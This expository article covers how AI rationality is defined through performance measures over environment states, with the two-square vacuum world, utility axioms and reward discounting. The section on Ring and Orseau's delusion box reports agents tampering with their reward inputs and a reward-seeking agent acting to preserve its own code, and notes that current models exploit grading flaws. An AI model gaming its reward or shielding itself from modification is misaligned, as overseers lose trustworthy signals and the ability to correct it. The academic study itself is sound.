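# Defining intelligence by the desirability of the environment states an agent produces

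## Agents, environments and the performance measure

Under one family of definitions in artificial intelligence (AI), an agent performs well if its actions lead to desirable states of the environment. It does not matter how the agent reached its decisions or whether it reasons like a person. The best-known version is the account of the rational agent in Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's *Artificial Intelligence* (2021), a textbook first published in 1995 and used at more than 1,400 schools. Related versions measure how unlikely such a good outcome would have been without the agent, or combine an agent's performance over many environments.

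Russell and Norvig sort definitions of intelligence by whether the standard is human performance or ideal rationality, and whether it applies to thought or behaviour. Alan Turing's test, which a computer passes if a human interrogator cannot tell its written answers from a person's, takes human behaviour as the standard. Cognitive scientists compare a program's reasoning steps with those of human subjects, and logicians since Aristotle have looked for rules of correct inference. Russell and Norvig choose rational behaviour, partly because correct inference is only one way of acting well. Someone who touches a hot stove does better to recoil by reflex than to deduce that the hand should move. Rationality also has an exact mathematical definition, so a designer can often derive from it an agent that provably meets it, which is largely impossible when the aim is to imitate people.

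Strictly speaking, Russell and Norvig's textbook defines rationality. This counts as a definition of intelligence because they consider rationality the useful sense of the word for people who build machines, much as aeronautical engineers made more progress once they stopped copying birds.

### Percepts, actions and the policy

An agent is anything that one can view as perceiving its environment through sensors and acting on it through actuators. A robot senses with cameras and acts with motors, while a piece of software senses by reading files and network packets and acts by writing them. An agent need not have a mind. Even a pocket calculator can be viewed as an agent that displays 4 after someone types in 2 + 2, but Russell and Norvig, who offer the notion as a tool for analysing systems, add that this would hardly help anyone understand calculators. The environment could in principle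 be the whole universe, but in practice it is the part whose state the designer cares about, which affects what the agent perceives and is affected by the agent's actions.

Agent and environment form a loop. At each step the environment is in some state, meaning the condition of the world outside the agent at that moment. The sensors deliver a percept, often only a partial view of the state. The agent acts, the environment passes into a new state, and a new percept follows. With s for states, p for percepts and a for actions, a run looks like this:

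s₀ → p₁ → a₁ → s₁ → p₂ → a₂ → s₂ → …

The agent's choice of action can depend only on its built-in knowledge and on all its percepts so far. A table that lists the agent's action after each possible sequence of percepts therefore describes its behaviour completely. This table is the agent's policy, which Russell and Norvig call the agent function. It is a function f: P* → A, where P* is the set of all finite sequences of percepts and A is the set of actions.

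Their standard illustration is a robotic vacuum cleaner in a world of two squares, A and B, each either clean or dirty. The robot perceives which square it is on and whether there is dirt there, which makes four possible percepts. It can move left, move right, suck up dirt or do nothing. One simple policy is to suck if the current square is dirty and otherwise to move to the other square. The table for that policy begins:

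| Percepts so far | Action |
|---|---|
| A is dirty | Suck |
| B is dirty | Suck |
| A is clean | Move right |
| B is clean | Move left |
| A is clean, and still clean at the next step | Move right |
| A is clean, but dirty at the next step | Suck |

For a robot that runs for 1,000 steps, the full table has 4 + 4² + … + 4¹⁰⁰⁰ rows, or about 1.5 × 10⁶⁰². Yet a program of a few lines produces the same behaviour, because this policy depends only on the latest percept. Russell and Norvig describe the key challenge for AI as getting rational behaviour from a smallish program instead of a vast table. A table for chess would need at least 10¹⁵⁰ entries, while the observable universe has fewer than 10⁸⁰ atoms.

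### Scoring what happens to the environment

A designer could fill in the right-hand column of the table in countless ways, and a definition of good behaviour has to pick out the right ones. Russell and Norvig do this by way of the environment. The agent's actions cause the environment to go through a sequence of states, and if the sequence is desirable, the agent has performed well. A performance measure makes this notion of desirability definite: it is an outside standard that gives a score to any sequence of environment states. Their advice is to build the measure from what one wants to achieve in the environment, and not from how one thinks the agent should behave. (A robot that earns points for each bit of dirt it collects can tip the dirt out and collect it again.)

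What is rational at a given time then depends on four things:

- the performance measure, which defines success
- what the agent already knows about its environment
- which actions are open to it
- everything it has perceived up to that point

A rational agent is one that, for each possible percept sequence, selects an action with the highest expected performance, given the evidence in that sequence and whatever knowledge the agent has built in. If V is the performance measure, K the built-in knowledge and T the last step, the rational choice after percepts p₁ to pₜ is the action a that maximises

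E[ V(s₀, s₁, …, s_T) | p₁, …, pₜ, a, K ].

E stands for the expected value, which is the average score over all the sequences of states that might follow, each weighted by its probability, assuming the agent also chooses well at later steps.

Under this definition, how well an agent performs depends on the states that actually came about, while whether it acted rationally depends on what it could expect at the time, so bad luck lowers its score without making its choice irrational.

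### The two-square world worked through

The robot's simple policy is a good test of the definition because one can calculate everything. Russell and Norvig assume a lifetime of 1,000 steps and award one point for each clean square at each step. The robot's program includes the layout but not the location of the dirt or the robot's starting square. Clean squares stay clean, sucking always removes the dirt, and the sensors are always accurate.

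Suppose that both squares are dirty and that the robot starts on A and earns one point for each clean square after each step. In step 1 it sucks, which leaves one clean square and earns one point. In step 2 it moves to B, which is still dirty, and earns one more. In step 3 it sucks again, and from then on both squares are clean. The 998 steps from 3 to 1,000 earn two points each, or 1,996 points, which brings the total to 1,998.

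Russell and Norvig state that no other policy can do better than the simple one and leave the proof as an exercise, which appears in *Intelligent Agents*, part of the book's online collection, AIMA Exercises. A dirty square becomes clean only when the robot stands on it and sucks. If both squares are dirty, the first cannot be cleaned before step 1, and the second cannot be cleaned before step 3 because the robot must move and suck again. The simple policy cleans them at exactly those steps. If only the other square is dirty, it cannot be cleaned before step 2, which is when the policy cleans it. The policy gets the highest attainable score from every starting position, so its expected score is the highest whatever the probabilities of those positions, and the robot is rational under these assumptions.

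Now subtract one point for every movement, to stand for electricity or noise. The robot still has a clean floor after step 3, but its policy keeps it shuttling between A and B for the remaining 997 steps. With the move in step 2 that makes 998 moves, and its score falls to 1,000. A robot that stops once it has found or made both squares clean moves only once and scores 1,997. The other starting positions give much the same picture:

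| Square under the robot / other square | Simple policy, moves free | Simple policy, one point per move | Robot that stops, one point per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| dirty / dirty | 1,998 | 1,000 | 1,997 |
| clean / dirty | 1,999 | 1,000 | 1,998 |
| dirty / clean | 2,000 | 1,001 | 1,999 |
| clean / clean | 2,000 | 1,000 | 1,999 |

The robot needs a memory to stop at the right time. When it perceives that B is clean, it should move if it has not yet seen A and rest if it has, but a rule that uses only the current percept cannot distinguish these cases. The penalty has changed which behaviour is best and therefore what kind of machine can be rational.

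Prior knowledge also matters. Suppose the robot has cleaned A in step 1 and assigns probability q to the other square being dirty. Moving there to check loses one point. If there is dirt, the robot can remove it in step 3 and gain an extra point in each of the last 998 steps. The trip is worth 998q − 1 points on average, so the robot should move if q is above 1 in 998. A robot with good reason to think dirt is rarer than that should stay where it is. The time left matters too, a point the AIMA Exercises raise in general form for measures that count only the first T steps. In step 1,000, even a robot that is sure the other square is dirty should not move, since it would lose a point and have no step left in which to suck.

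A machine is therefore rational only relative to a task. The robot is rational when moves carry no penalty, but the same program on the same floor becomes irrational once each move loses a point. *Intelligent Agents and Environments*, a set of slides from an introductory course at Drake University, uses the robot to show that its policy is rational for someone who only wants a clean environment, but not for someone who also wants to limit the number of steps. Other changes to the task also change which behaviour is rational. If clean squares can become dirty again, the robot should go back now and then to check, and if it lacks a map, it should explore.

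Rationality is relative to a performance measure, and under some measures the word "rational" doesn't distinguish one agent from another. One of the AIMA Exercises asks whether there is a task environment in which every agent is rational. There is, because if the measure gives every sequence of states the same score, a robot that never moves is as rational as any other agent. Calling an agent rational without naming the measure and the environment therefore leaves open whether it can do anything difficult.

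### Writing down the task

Since the verdict depends on so much besides the agent, Russell and Norvig tell designers to specify the task environment before anything else. They use four headings, performance measure, environment, actuators and sensors, with the acronym PEAS. Alongside the vacuum robot they give the example of an automated taxi:

| | Two-square vacuum robot | Automated taxi |
|---|---|---|
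| Performance measure | One point per clean square per step | Safe, fast, legal and comfortable trips; low fuel use and wear; profit |
| Environment | Two squares, with or without dirt | Roads, other traffic, pedestrians, stray animals, passengers |
| Actuators | Movement to left and right, suction | Steering, accelerator, brake, display or voice |
| Sensors | Location and dirt under the robot | Cameras, lidar, speedometer, satellite positioning, passenger input |

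PEAS describes the problem. It overlaps with the four things on which rationality depends, but it leaves out what the agent knows about the environment and what it has perceived so far. Both affect which action is rational at a given moment.

The taxi also shows how much the vacuum world simplifies. Its performance measure lists several good qualities, and Russell and Norvig acknowledge that some of them conflict, since a faster trip may be less safe or less comfortable. Until someone settles the trade-offs, the list does not rank one journey above another, and a rational agent has no maximum to aim for.

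### Where the measure sits

The vacuum robot's program contains a rule for dirty squares and a rule for clean ones, but no reference to points. Only someone assessing the robot uses the score. Russell and Norvig write that such an agent may do the right thing without knowing why. They had already separated the program from the score in the first edition (1995). In *Intelligent Agents*, the chapter that introduces the definition, they used the headings percepts, actions, goals and environment, and explained in a footnote that the goals "do not necessarily have to be represented within the agent". The goals describe the standard by which someone will judge the design.

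Some agents carry a utility function, which the later textbook describes as essentially an internal version of the performance measure. An agent that maximises its utility function is rational by the external measure provided that the two agree. For agents that learn, Russell and Norvig insist that the performance standard stay fixed and outside the agent, because an agent able to alter the standard could fit it to its own behaviour. Percepts alone cannot replace the standard. A chess program may perceive that it has checkmated its opponent, but that percept does not indicate that checkmate is good.

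If the measure comes from outside, someone has to supply it, and the textbook's wording on this point has changed more than any other part of the definition. In 1995 Russell and Norvig called for an "objective performance measure imposed by some authority", meaning that outside observers should decide what success in an environment is. They rejected the alternative of asking the agent how satisfied it was, because some agents could not answer and others would delude themselves. Martin (2010) uses similar wording, "an objective criterion for success of an agent's behavior", in *Agents*, a set of lecture slides based on those for the second edition.

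The third edition, of 2010, no longer mentions the authority. Its chapter *Intelligent Agents* evaluates an agent's behaviour by its consequences, according to whether the resulting sequence of states is desirable, and specifies that these are states of the environment, not of the agent. It adds that no single measure suits all tasks and that a designer will typically devise one to fit the circumstances. The first edition had already mentioned, in its discussion of simulators, that a measure can depend on the whole sequence of environment states, and the second, of 2003, already judged the agent by how desirable that sequence was.

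In the fourth edition, published in 2020, Russell and Norvig write that moral philosophers have several notions of the right thing, but that "AI has generally stuck to one notion called consequentialism", the evaluation of behaviour by its consequences. They also explain whose preferences determine what is desirable. Humans have preferences of their own, so a person's rationality is judged by their success in satisfying those preferences. Machines, in their view, have none, so the performance measure is initially in the mind of the designer or the users.

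The definition of the rational agent has barely changed between editions. The 1995 edition called it the "ideal" rational agent, and later editions dropped the adjective, but the agent still chooses the action it expects to score best on the performance measure, given its percepts and built-in knowledge. The larger change concerns the objective, which earlier editions assumed the designer would supply. The preface to the fourth edition drops the assumption that the objective is fixed and known to the system, partly because it is hard to write down correctly and partly because copies of one program may go to many users whose preferences no designer can foresee. An agent may therefore have to start out uncertain about the measure people will judge it by, and learn more about it over time.

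## Whether to judge the world, the agent's inputs or its conduct

Russell and Norvig's performance measure scores environment states, but a designer could score other things. For the vacuum robot, the options include these:

| What the measure scores | Example |
|---|---|
| Environment states | One point per clean square at each step |
| The agent's opinion of itself | The robot's own rating of its work |
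| Percepts, including rewards | One point whenever the dirt sensor shows a clean square |
| Actions | One point each time the robot sucks |
| Whole histories of percepts and actions | One point for each square visited for the first time and found dirty |

These measures can disagree even when the robot works perfectly. Suppose both squares are dirty and the robot starts on A. If it earns a point whenever its sensor shows a clean square, it can suck once, stay on A and get the highest possible score while B stays dirty. Counting clean squares would give it only 1,000 points, compared with 1,998 for a robot that cleans both. If it earns points for sucking, it can suck 1,000 times on the same spot.

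Russell and Norvig write in the third edition's *Intelligent Agents* that an agent judged by its own opinion could achieve perfect rationality just by deluding itself that its performance was perfect. People do something similar, known as "sour grapes", when they fail to win a Nobel Prize and decide they never really wanted one.

Environment states can be harder to measure than an agent's inputs or conduct. The 1995 version of *Intelligent Agents* notes in a footnote that weighing the dirt a robot has collected is easier than determining how clean the floor is.

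A measure that scores only states counts percepts and actions only for their effect on those states. *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, a paper on evaluating agent programs, defines an agent's value this way, as the utility of the sequence of states its actions bring about.

### The delusion box

An agent that cannot change its score by changing its opinion may still be able to change it by tampering with its inputs. In reinforcement learning, a common way to train agents, the agent receives a number at each step, called the reward, that indicates how well it is doing. Legg and Hutter's measure of universal intelligence adds up such rewards. The reward is part of the agent's input, or percept, so an agent that controls its percepts controls its reward.

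Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), studied what such agents would do, using variants of AIXI. AIXI is an idealised agent that considers every computable environment consistent with its history and takes the action with the highest expected utility. No computer could run AIXI, but it is useful for studying what an agent would do with no practical limits on its reasoning.

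Ring and Orseau place a "delusion box" between the agent and the rest of its environment. Each action consists of an ordinary action and a short program for the box. The environment produces an observation, the box runs the program on it, and the agent receives the result. The initial program passes observations on unchanged. The agent does not know at first that the box exists, but Ring and Orseau assume that it has explored enough to consider the box's existence highly probable. They then consider four kinds of agent.

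**The reinforcement-learning agent** maximises its reward, which is at most 1 per step. It can program the box to show a reward of 1 every time. Let p be the probability it gives to the box's existence and r the average reward it expects without using the box. Using the box is worth at least p per step. Not using it is worth at most pr + (1 − p), since no reward can exceed 1 even if there is no box. The agent will therefore use the box once

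p > 1/(2 − r).

If the agent expects an average reward of 0.5 from honest work, p has to exceed two thirds; if it expects 0.9, p has to exceed about 0.91. An agent that expects more reward from honest work therefore needs stronger evidence, but enough exploration can provide it.

**The goal-seeking agent** gets utility 1 when its observations indicate that it has reached its goal, and each step of delay halves the value. Suppose actually reaching the goal takes ten steps, but three observations are enough to look like success. The box is then worth using if p exceeds 2³⁻¹⁰, or 1 in 128.

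**The prediction-seeking agent** earns a point whenever it correctly predicts its next observation. It uses the box to produce observations that are easy to predict, because it might predict those from the real environment wrongly.

**The knowledge-seeking agent** wants observations that rule out as many candidate environments as possible. The box can only return what the agent has programmed into it, which gives the agent no more information about the environment behind the box, so the agent will not use the box consistently.

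Ring and Orseau present these results as statements with supporting arguments, not as full theorems. Their statement about the knowledge-seeking agent covers a version that already knows its environment, but they expect the learning version to behave similarly.

The word "delusion" is slightly misleading for the first agent. It alters its reward but can leave the rest of the percept alone, so it may still know that the floor is dirty. The goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents have to replace their other observations too, so they can no longer see the real state of the environment. All three act rationally by their own measures. Ring and Orseau regard the box as an abstraction of real shortcuts, such as reprogramming the hardware that delivers the reward. Present-day AI models do something similar when they exploit flaws in how they are graded.

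A measure over percepts does not always lead an agent to use the box. The knowledge-seeking agent avoids the box because it needs information from outside, but its aim is very specialised, and it would not be good at a task such as vacuuming.

Ring and Orseau also consider an environment that can rewrite the agent's program. In a simplified case, the best reinforcement-learning agent behaves exactly like an agent whose only aim is to preserve its own code, because the box already guarantees full reward and the agent can lose it only if something changes the program that operates the box.

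### Scoring a model of the world

Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, proposes a way to make an agent care about the world behind its percepts. For example, when his dogs are out of sight, he can still judge from his mental model of the world that they are in the kitchen, resting and reasonably happy. He wants the dogs to be well, so a false but pleasant observation would not give him what he wants.

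An agent built on this plan works in two steps. It first infers a model of the environment from its history of actions and observations, and then computes its utility from that model. Let h be the history, q the most probable model, and z a possible sequence of the model's internal states. The utility is

u(h) = Σ P(z | h, q) · u_q(h, z).

The agent considers what the world may be like given everything it has done and observed, scores each possibility, and averages the scores, weighting each by its probability.

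In the simpler of Hibbard's two examples, the environment contains a variable that is either true or false. It keeps its value for four steps and then takes a new value at random. The agent earns one point each time it correctly predicts the next value. The agent can observe the variable through its sensor, but it can also make the sensor show any value.

The agent averages 0.875 if it leaves the sensor alone, because it can predict three steps out of four with certainty and guesses the other correctly half the time. If it permanently overrides the sensor, it has to guess at every step and averages 0.5. The false readings do not raise its utility, because the agent has learned that its own actions produce them, so it has a reason to keep the sensor accurate. In the other example, the agent never observes the relevant variable and has to infer it from two others, and it again does best by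 leaving its sensors alone.

In general, the agent gets more utility when it can estimate the state of the world more accurately, which usually requires it to keep observing. But Hibbard acknowledges that further observations have no value if the world is deterministic and the agent has learned an accurate model of it. The agent would then gain nothing by deluding itself, but it would also have no reason to protect its sensors.

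Hibbard acknowledges that the two examples do not show that every agent of this kind avoids delusion. He does prove that an agent would not replace its utility function with one that is easier to satisfy. The proof assumes that the agent changes itself only when the change is strictly better by its current standard, and that the environment cannot read or alter the agent's program.

Under Hibbard's method, an agent can care about the right thing and still do terrible damage, because it never sees environment states directly and acts on a model that may be wrong. Hibbard's web page *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* gives the example of someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer and shoots himself while trying to dry his hair.

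The designer also has to state the goal before the agent has learned the model it will use to pursue it. In one of Hibbard's examples, utility is 1 when John Smith is healthy and 0 otherwise. The agent has to find what corresponds to John Smith and to his health in its model. The designer can supply a name, an address and photographs, but this description may match nothing in the model, or several things. Hibbard thinks this approach can work in the physical world, which designers know a good deal about, but not in an environment they know nothing about.

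*Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) explains that because the agent infers its model from its whole history, its utility must also be a function of that history. Inside the agent, a goal about the world thus becomes a function of percepts and actions. Unlike the reward-seeking agent, this agent uses its history as evidence about the world. The history has to include actions, because otherwise the agent could not account for having covered its own sensors.

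### When a better description has no place for the goal

Even a goal that matches a learning agent's model may no longer match if the agent replaces that model with a better one. In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, de Blanc (2011) calls the agent's description of the world its ontology. An ontological crisis occurs when the agent adopts a new ontology in which its old goal is not well defined.

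Suppose an agent trained in classical physics aims to keep a region at a certain temperature, and its utility function defines temperature by the movement of atoms. The agent then switches to quantum physics, where atoms are not clearly defined objects and may not appear in the description at all. It now predicts the world better, but it can no longer score the outcomes it predicts, so it has to translate its goal into the new description before it can plan.

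A utility function over percepts avoids this problem, because the possible percepts stay the same whatever the agent believes about their causes. De Blanc still finds this unsatisfactory because people build agents to change the environment, and a reward signal is only a proxy that the agent may manipulate. A goal about the world gives the agent less reason to tamper with the signal, but it can lose its meaning.

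De Blanc proposes a method for translating between an agent's old and new models of the world, and tests it on a corridor. The agent thinks the corridor has four places and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then discovers that there are five places. The method looks for translations in both directions that let each model predict the other's movements and sensor readings as closely as possible.

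In the best of ten runs, the two ends of the new corridor corresponded to the two ends of the old one. The new second place corresponded to the old second, and the new fourth to the old third. The new middle place was about equally likely to correspond to the old second or third. The right-hand end therefore kept its utility of 1 and every other place had a utility of 0, which is the desired result.

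Other goals are less clear. If the agent had wanted to stand on the third of the four places, the same translation would give the new fourth place a utility of 1 and the new third place about 0.5, so the agent would go to the fourth place, next to the right-hand end. But the designer might have meant the third place from the left, and the old description gave no reason to distinguish the two.

De Blanc calls the method ad hoc. It applies only to a certain class of finite-state models and is impractical for large ones. A person judging an agent from outside can reconsider what a goal meant when a hard case comes up, but an agent acting alone needs an answer beforehand.

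### A measure for every policy

A measure over whole histories can take every percept and action into account. The drawback is that every policy is then optimal for some such measure.

Shah, in *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior*, gives a simple construction. Take any policy. For each history h and each possible next action a, let

U(h, a) = 1 if the policy takes action a after history h, and 0 otherwise.

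The policy earns one point at every step. No policy can earn more, and one that ever acts differently earns less.

A vacuum robot that never moves or sucks has the policy of doing nothing after every history, so the measure awards one point for each step in which a robot does nothing. Over 1,000 steps, the motionless robot scores 1,000, the maximum. A robot that sucks once and otherwise does nothing scores 999. The simple cleaning policy, which always either sucks or moves, scores 0. These scores don't depend on where the dirt is or what the robot knows. The motionless robot is also optimal if the history is scored once, at the end, with 1 if every action fits the policy and 0 otherwise.

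Shah's measure can rank a single pattern of behaviour as best, unlike a measure that gives every history the same score, but that pattern can be any pattern we like. AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* gives the example of a creature that just twitches, which also maximises expected utility for a suitable utility function.

*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) had already used a similar construction for a different purpose. Let H be the set of histories in which an agent behaves as its user intends. A reward function that rewards the agent every few steps if and only if its history is in H makes the intended behaviour optimal. This shows that a suitable reward function exists as long as H is not empty, but not how to find one. Leike and colleagues note that a learned reward model might be unable to represent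 such a function or might need too much data to learn it.

Russell and Norvig's restriction to sequences of environment states does not remove the problem, because these sequences contain traces of what the agent did. A performance measure can give a score of 1 to every sequence of states that a chosen policy could produce and 0 to all others. That policy is then certain to score 1. Other policies may tie with it, because some actions leave no trace, such as sucking on a clean square in the two-square world, but none can score higher.

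The definition becomes empty when someone looks at the behaviour first and concludes that the agent must be maximising something. Choosing the measure before judging the agent avoids this difficulty. If both squares are dirty and each clean square earns a point per step, the motionless robot scores 0 and is a bad cleaner.

Shah criticised an argument of roughly this kind, which holds that very intelligent systems would avoid inconsistent choices and so would act as if they maximised expected utility. *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* gives the example of someone whose preferences between cities run in a circle and who wastes a lot of time on taxi rides. But the rides are a waste only if all that matters is which city the person is in. If whole journeys count as outcomes, the person may like riding in circles. Shah concludes that consistency alone doesn't show that a system pursues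 goals in the ordinary sense. *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (2019) broadly agrees but describes the issue as more complex, and its author later had doubts about the two definitions it used.

### Limits on what the measure can score

The most direct limit is to score only the final state. The Alignment Forum post *a simple toy coherence theorem* analyzes this case for a deterministic world in which the agent can see the current state. Suppose every state is reachable from every other, and consider an agent that always stays where it is. If it starts in state S, it ends in S, although it could have reached any other state. Its policy is therefore optimal only if no other final state is worth more than S. The same is true for every starting state, so the policy is optimal only if all final states are worth the same.

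The vacuum world shows why it matters which states the robot can reach. The robot can remove dirt but not add it, so someone who likes dirt and scores only the final state would consider a motionless robot optimal. If the robot could also add dirt and had enough time, staying still would no longer always be optimal, because a robot that starts with clean squares should spread some dirt.

The post also points out that any policy can again be optimal if one may reward earlier steps freely. On this view, the important question is whether a system maximises utility over some specific set of things. The proof extends to nearly optimal policies, but it fails when the agent is uncertain about the current state, as the vacuum robot is before it has seen the other square.

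Reinforcement learning usually uses a different limit, under which the reward may depend on the current state, the action and the next state, but not on earlier history. Because such a reward can depend on actions, it can still prescribe conduct, as some moral rules do. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) shows that if one chooses any non-empty set of acceptable actions for each state, and gives a reward of 0 for those actions and −1 for all others, the optimal policies are exactly those that stick to acceptable actions. For example, doing nothing can be the only acceptable action in every state.

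This limit excludes some tasks. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) considers a robot on a grid that should always move in the same direction, whether left, right, up or down. The reward cannot depend on which way the robot went before, so if all four policies are optimal, every direction is optimal on every square, and a robot that zigzags is optimal too.

Abel and colleagues also tested randomly chosen tasks in small environments, usually with four states and three actions. Each task was a set of acceptable policies. Nearly all the settings they tried included some tasks that no reward function of this type could express. People may care about some of these tasks. Russell and Norvig compare a robot that does a mediocre job all the time with one that cleans energetically but takes long breaks. If average cleanliness is the same, a measure that adds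 up points for clean squares cannot distinguish them. To prefer one of them, the measure has to take account of how the states follow one another.

One can also limit which features of the world count. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) measures how far an agent's behaviour is directed towards variables chosen by an observer. If the observer suspects that a mouse's goal depends on where the cheese is, but does not know how, the method considers every utility function of the cheese's location. It considers utility functions of the mouse's twitches only if the observer includes twitches among the variables.

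*Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) instead favours simple reward functions, such as those that give points in only a few states. It also proposes counting nearly optimal policies, since real agents are rarely perfect. A preference for simplicity would count against a reward function that lists thousands of unrelated actions. It is less effective against the motionless robot, because "one point for doing nothing" is a very short rule, and the only way to exclude it is to leave actions out of the measure.

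Another approach is to fix the options and test the agent's choices between them. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) applies this to AI models, using theorems that give the exact conditions observable behaviour must meet to fit a given notion of rationality. An objective consistent with that notion can explain a model's choices if and only if the choices meet these conditions.

All these limits depend on how one describes the world. If a state's description includes a complete record of the agent's past actions, even a measure based only on the final state can reward any policy. Judging only states limits which policies can be rewarded only when the states leave out most of what the agent did and keep the things people care about, such as whether the floor is clean.

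## How desirability is turned into a score

Scoring environment states was easy in the vacuum world, because anyone can count clean squares, but most desirable things do not come in units. A designer may know only which outcomes count as success, or only that one outcome is better than another. The usual ways of writing down what is desirable differ in how much information they carry:

| Standard | What it contains | What it leaves open |
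|---|---|---|
| Goal | Which outcomes count as success | Whether one failure is worse than another |
| Preference ordering | Which of two outcomes is better | By how much |
| Utility function | How large the differences between outcomes are, compared with each other | The unit and the zero point |
| Reward | A number for each step | How to combine the numbers over time |

A goal gives the least information about desirability. Abel and colleagues describe a small grid in which one square is an agent's target and another is on fire. "Reach the target as quickly as possible" specifies the best behaviour, but it does not distinguish an agent that walks into the fire from one that never leaves its starting square. That distinction matters when training the agent, because training often fails to produce the best behaviour.

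### When a ranking is not enough

Five possible states of the world can be ranked from worst to best as A, B, C, D and E. An agent that knows exactly what each action leads to needs only this ranking to choose between actions. But one action might lead to B with probability 30% and to D with probability 70%, while another leads to A with probability 40% and to E with probability 60%. The second action offers the only chance of the best state and the only risk of the worst one, and the ranking does not indicate whether the chance is worth the risk. Alex Altair gives this example in a comment on *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, a post about measuring how strongly a system steers the world.

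Numbers settle the matter, but the answer depends on which numbers one chooses:

| Utilities of A, B, C, D, E | 30% B, 70% D | 40% A, 60% E |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| 0, 1, 2, 3, 5 | 2.4 | 3.0 |
| 0, 1, 2, 3, 3.5 | 2.4 | 2.1 |

All three rows have the same ranking, but the two gambles tie in one, the A/E gamble wins in another, and the B/D gamble wins in the third.

Some gambles can be compared using only the ranking of outcomes. For example, a 30% chance of B and a 70% chance of D is better than a 30% chance of A and a 70% chance of C under any utilities that respect the ranking. Most realistic choices require numerical utilities, though, because each option is better in some respects and worse in others.

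The same gap appears when an agent passes through several states in turn. A bare ranking doesn't settle whether two days in C are better than one in A and one in E. *Some Problems with Ordinal Optimization Frame* points out that such a ranking lets us compare runs by their worst, best or median state, but not by their average. Numbering the states 0, 1, 2 and so on from the bottom, as in the first row of the table, would allow an average, but the post calls this "an unjustified hack" because it assumes that all steps in the ranking are equally large.

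Altair thinks that some processes need only a ranking of states. In natural selection, for example, mutations occur at random and some of the organisms die, without anything weighing probabilities beforehand. An agent that chooses between actions with uncertain results does need to weigh probabilities.

### The von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms

Where could the numbers come from? According to *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, Frank Ramsey pointed out in 1926 that a person's choices under uncertainty reveal more than how the person ranks outcomes. John von Neumann rediscovered the idea and published a simpler version with Oskar Morgenstern in 1944. Their theorem starts from preferences between gambles. Write X ≽ Y if X is at least as good as Y, and pX + (1 − p)Y for a gamble that gives X with probability p and Y otherwise. The axioms are:

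- **Completeness:** for any X and Y, either X ≽ Y or Y ≽ X, or both.
- **Transitivity:** if X ≽ Y and Y ≽ Z, then X ≽ Z.
- **Independence:** for any Z and any p above 0 and below 1, X ≽ Y if and only if pX + (1 − p)Z ≽ pY + (1 − p)Z.
- **Continuity:** if X ≽ Y ≽ Z, there is some probability p at which pX + (1 − p)Z is exactly as good as Y.

Completeness requires that, for any two options, someone either prefers one or is indifferent between them. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) explain Independence with an example about food. Someone who prefers an apple to a banana should also prefer a coin flip between an apple and chocolate to a coin flip between a banana and chocolate, because the chance of getting chocolate is the same in both.

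Preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function u such that the better of two gambles always has the higher expected utility.

One can construct the function by asking questions. Give A, the worst state, a utility of 0 and E, the best, a utility of 1. Then offer the person a choice between D for certain and a gamble between E and A, and vary the odds until the person no longer minds which it is. If this happens at a 75% chance of E, the utility of D is 0.75. Suppose the same procedure gives 0.25 for B. In the B/D gamble, one may now replace each state with the equally good gamble between E and A, which makes the overall chance of E

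0.3 × 0.25 + 0.7 × 0.75 = 0.6.

But the other gamble is a 60% chance of E and a 40% chance of A, so the two are equally good for this person.

These utilities run from 0 to 1, while those in the first row of the table run from 0 to 4. They represent the same preferences. The axioms fix utilities only up to a transformation

v = au + b, with a > 0,

just as Celsius and Fahrenheit describe the same temperatures with a different unit and zero point. If we multiply the utilities 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 by 10 and add 50, both gambles come to 74 and still tie. If we square them instead, the ranking stays the same but the gambles come to 6.6 and 9.6, so the squared numbers represent different preferences.

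It is therefore meaningless to say that an outcome has a utility of 4, or that it is twice as good as one with a utility of 2. Ratios between differences in utility do have meaning, so we can say that the step from D to E is half as large as the step from B to D. In *The syntax and semantics of goals*, Abel and Ho (2026) make the same point about rewards, arguing that a reward of "7" has meaning only through the preferences it helps to represent.

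The differences in utility describe which gambles someone would accept. They don't necessarily show how strongly the person desires each outcome. *Expected utility* (2002) notes that Leonard Savage warned against confusing von Neumann–Morgenstern utility with the older idea of utility in situations without risk, and that Kenneth Arrow called measurable utility under certainty "a meaningless concept". Someone may place D close to E because E is hardly any better or because they dislike taking risks, and the procedure with the gambles gives the same number in either case.

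### Adding up scores over time

Reinforcement learning measures desirability with a reward at each step. A run of 1,000 steps produces 1,000 rewards, which have to be combined before agents can be compared. *Reward Objectives for Robust (PO)MDPs* (2026) lists four common ways to do this: the total up to a fixed time, the total over an unlimited time, a discounted sum that gives later rewards less weight, and the long-run average per step.

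These can disagree about which agent is better. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, compare two agents in the same environment. One quickly finds a way to earn a reward of 0.9 in every cycle. The other explores for 80 cycles, earning 0.2 per cycle on average, and from then on earns 1.0. Their totals are:

| Cycles | Quick agent | Exploring agent |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90 | 36 |
| 640 | 576 | 576 |
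| 1,000 | 900 | 936 |

The quick agent is ahead until cycle 640, when the exploring agent catches up. Over unlimited time both totals are infinite, so they can't distinguish the agents. The exploring agent has the higher long-run average, 1.0 to 0.9, and would still have it if the exploration had taken a million cycles.

Discounting is the standard compromise. One chooses a discount rate γ between 0 and 1 and multiplies the reward in cycle i by γⁱ. In Legg and Hutter's notation, the value of an agent is

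V = (1/Γ) · E[ γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + … ], where Γ = γ + γ² + γ³ + …

Dividing by Γ turns the sum into a weighted average of the rewards. With γ = 0.95, a reward of 0.7 counts as about 0.42 if it is 10 steps away and about 0.004 if it is 100 steps away. As a rule of thumb, the agent looks 1/(1 − γ) steps ahead, or 20 steps here.

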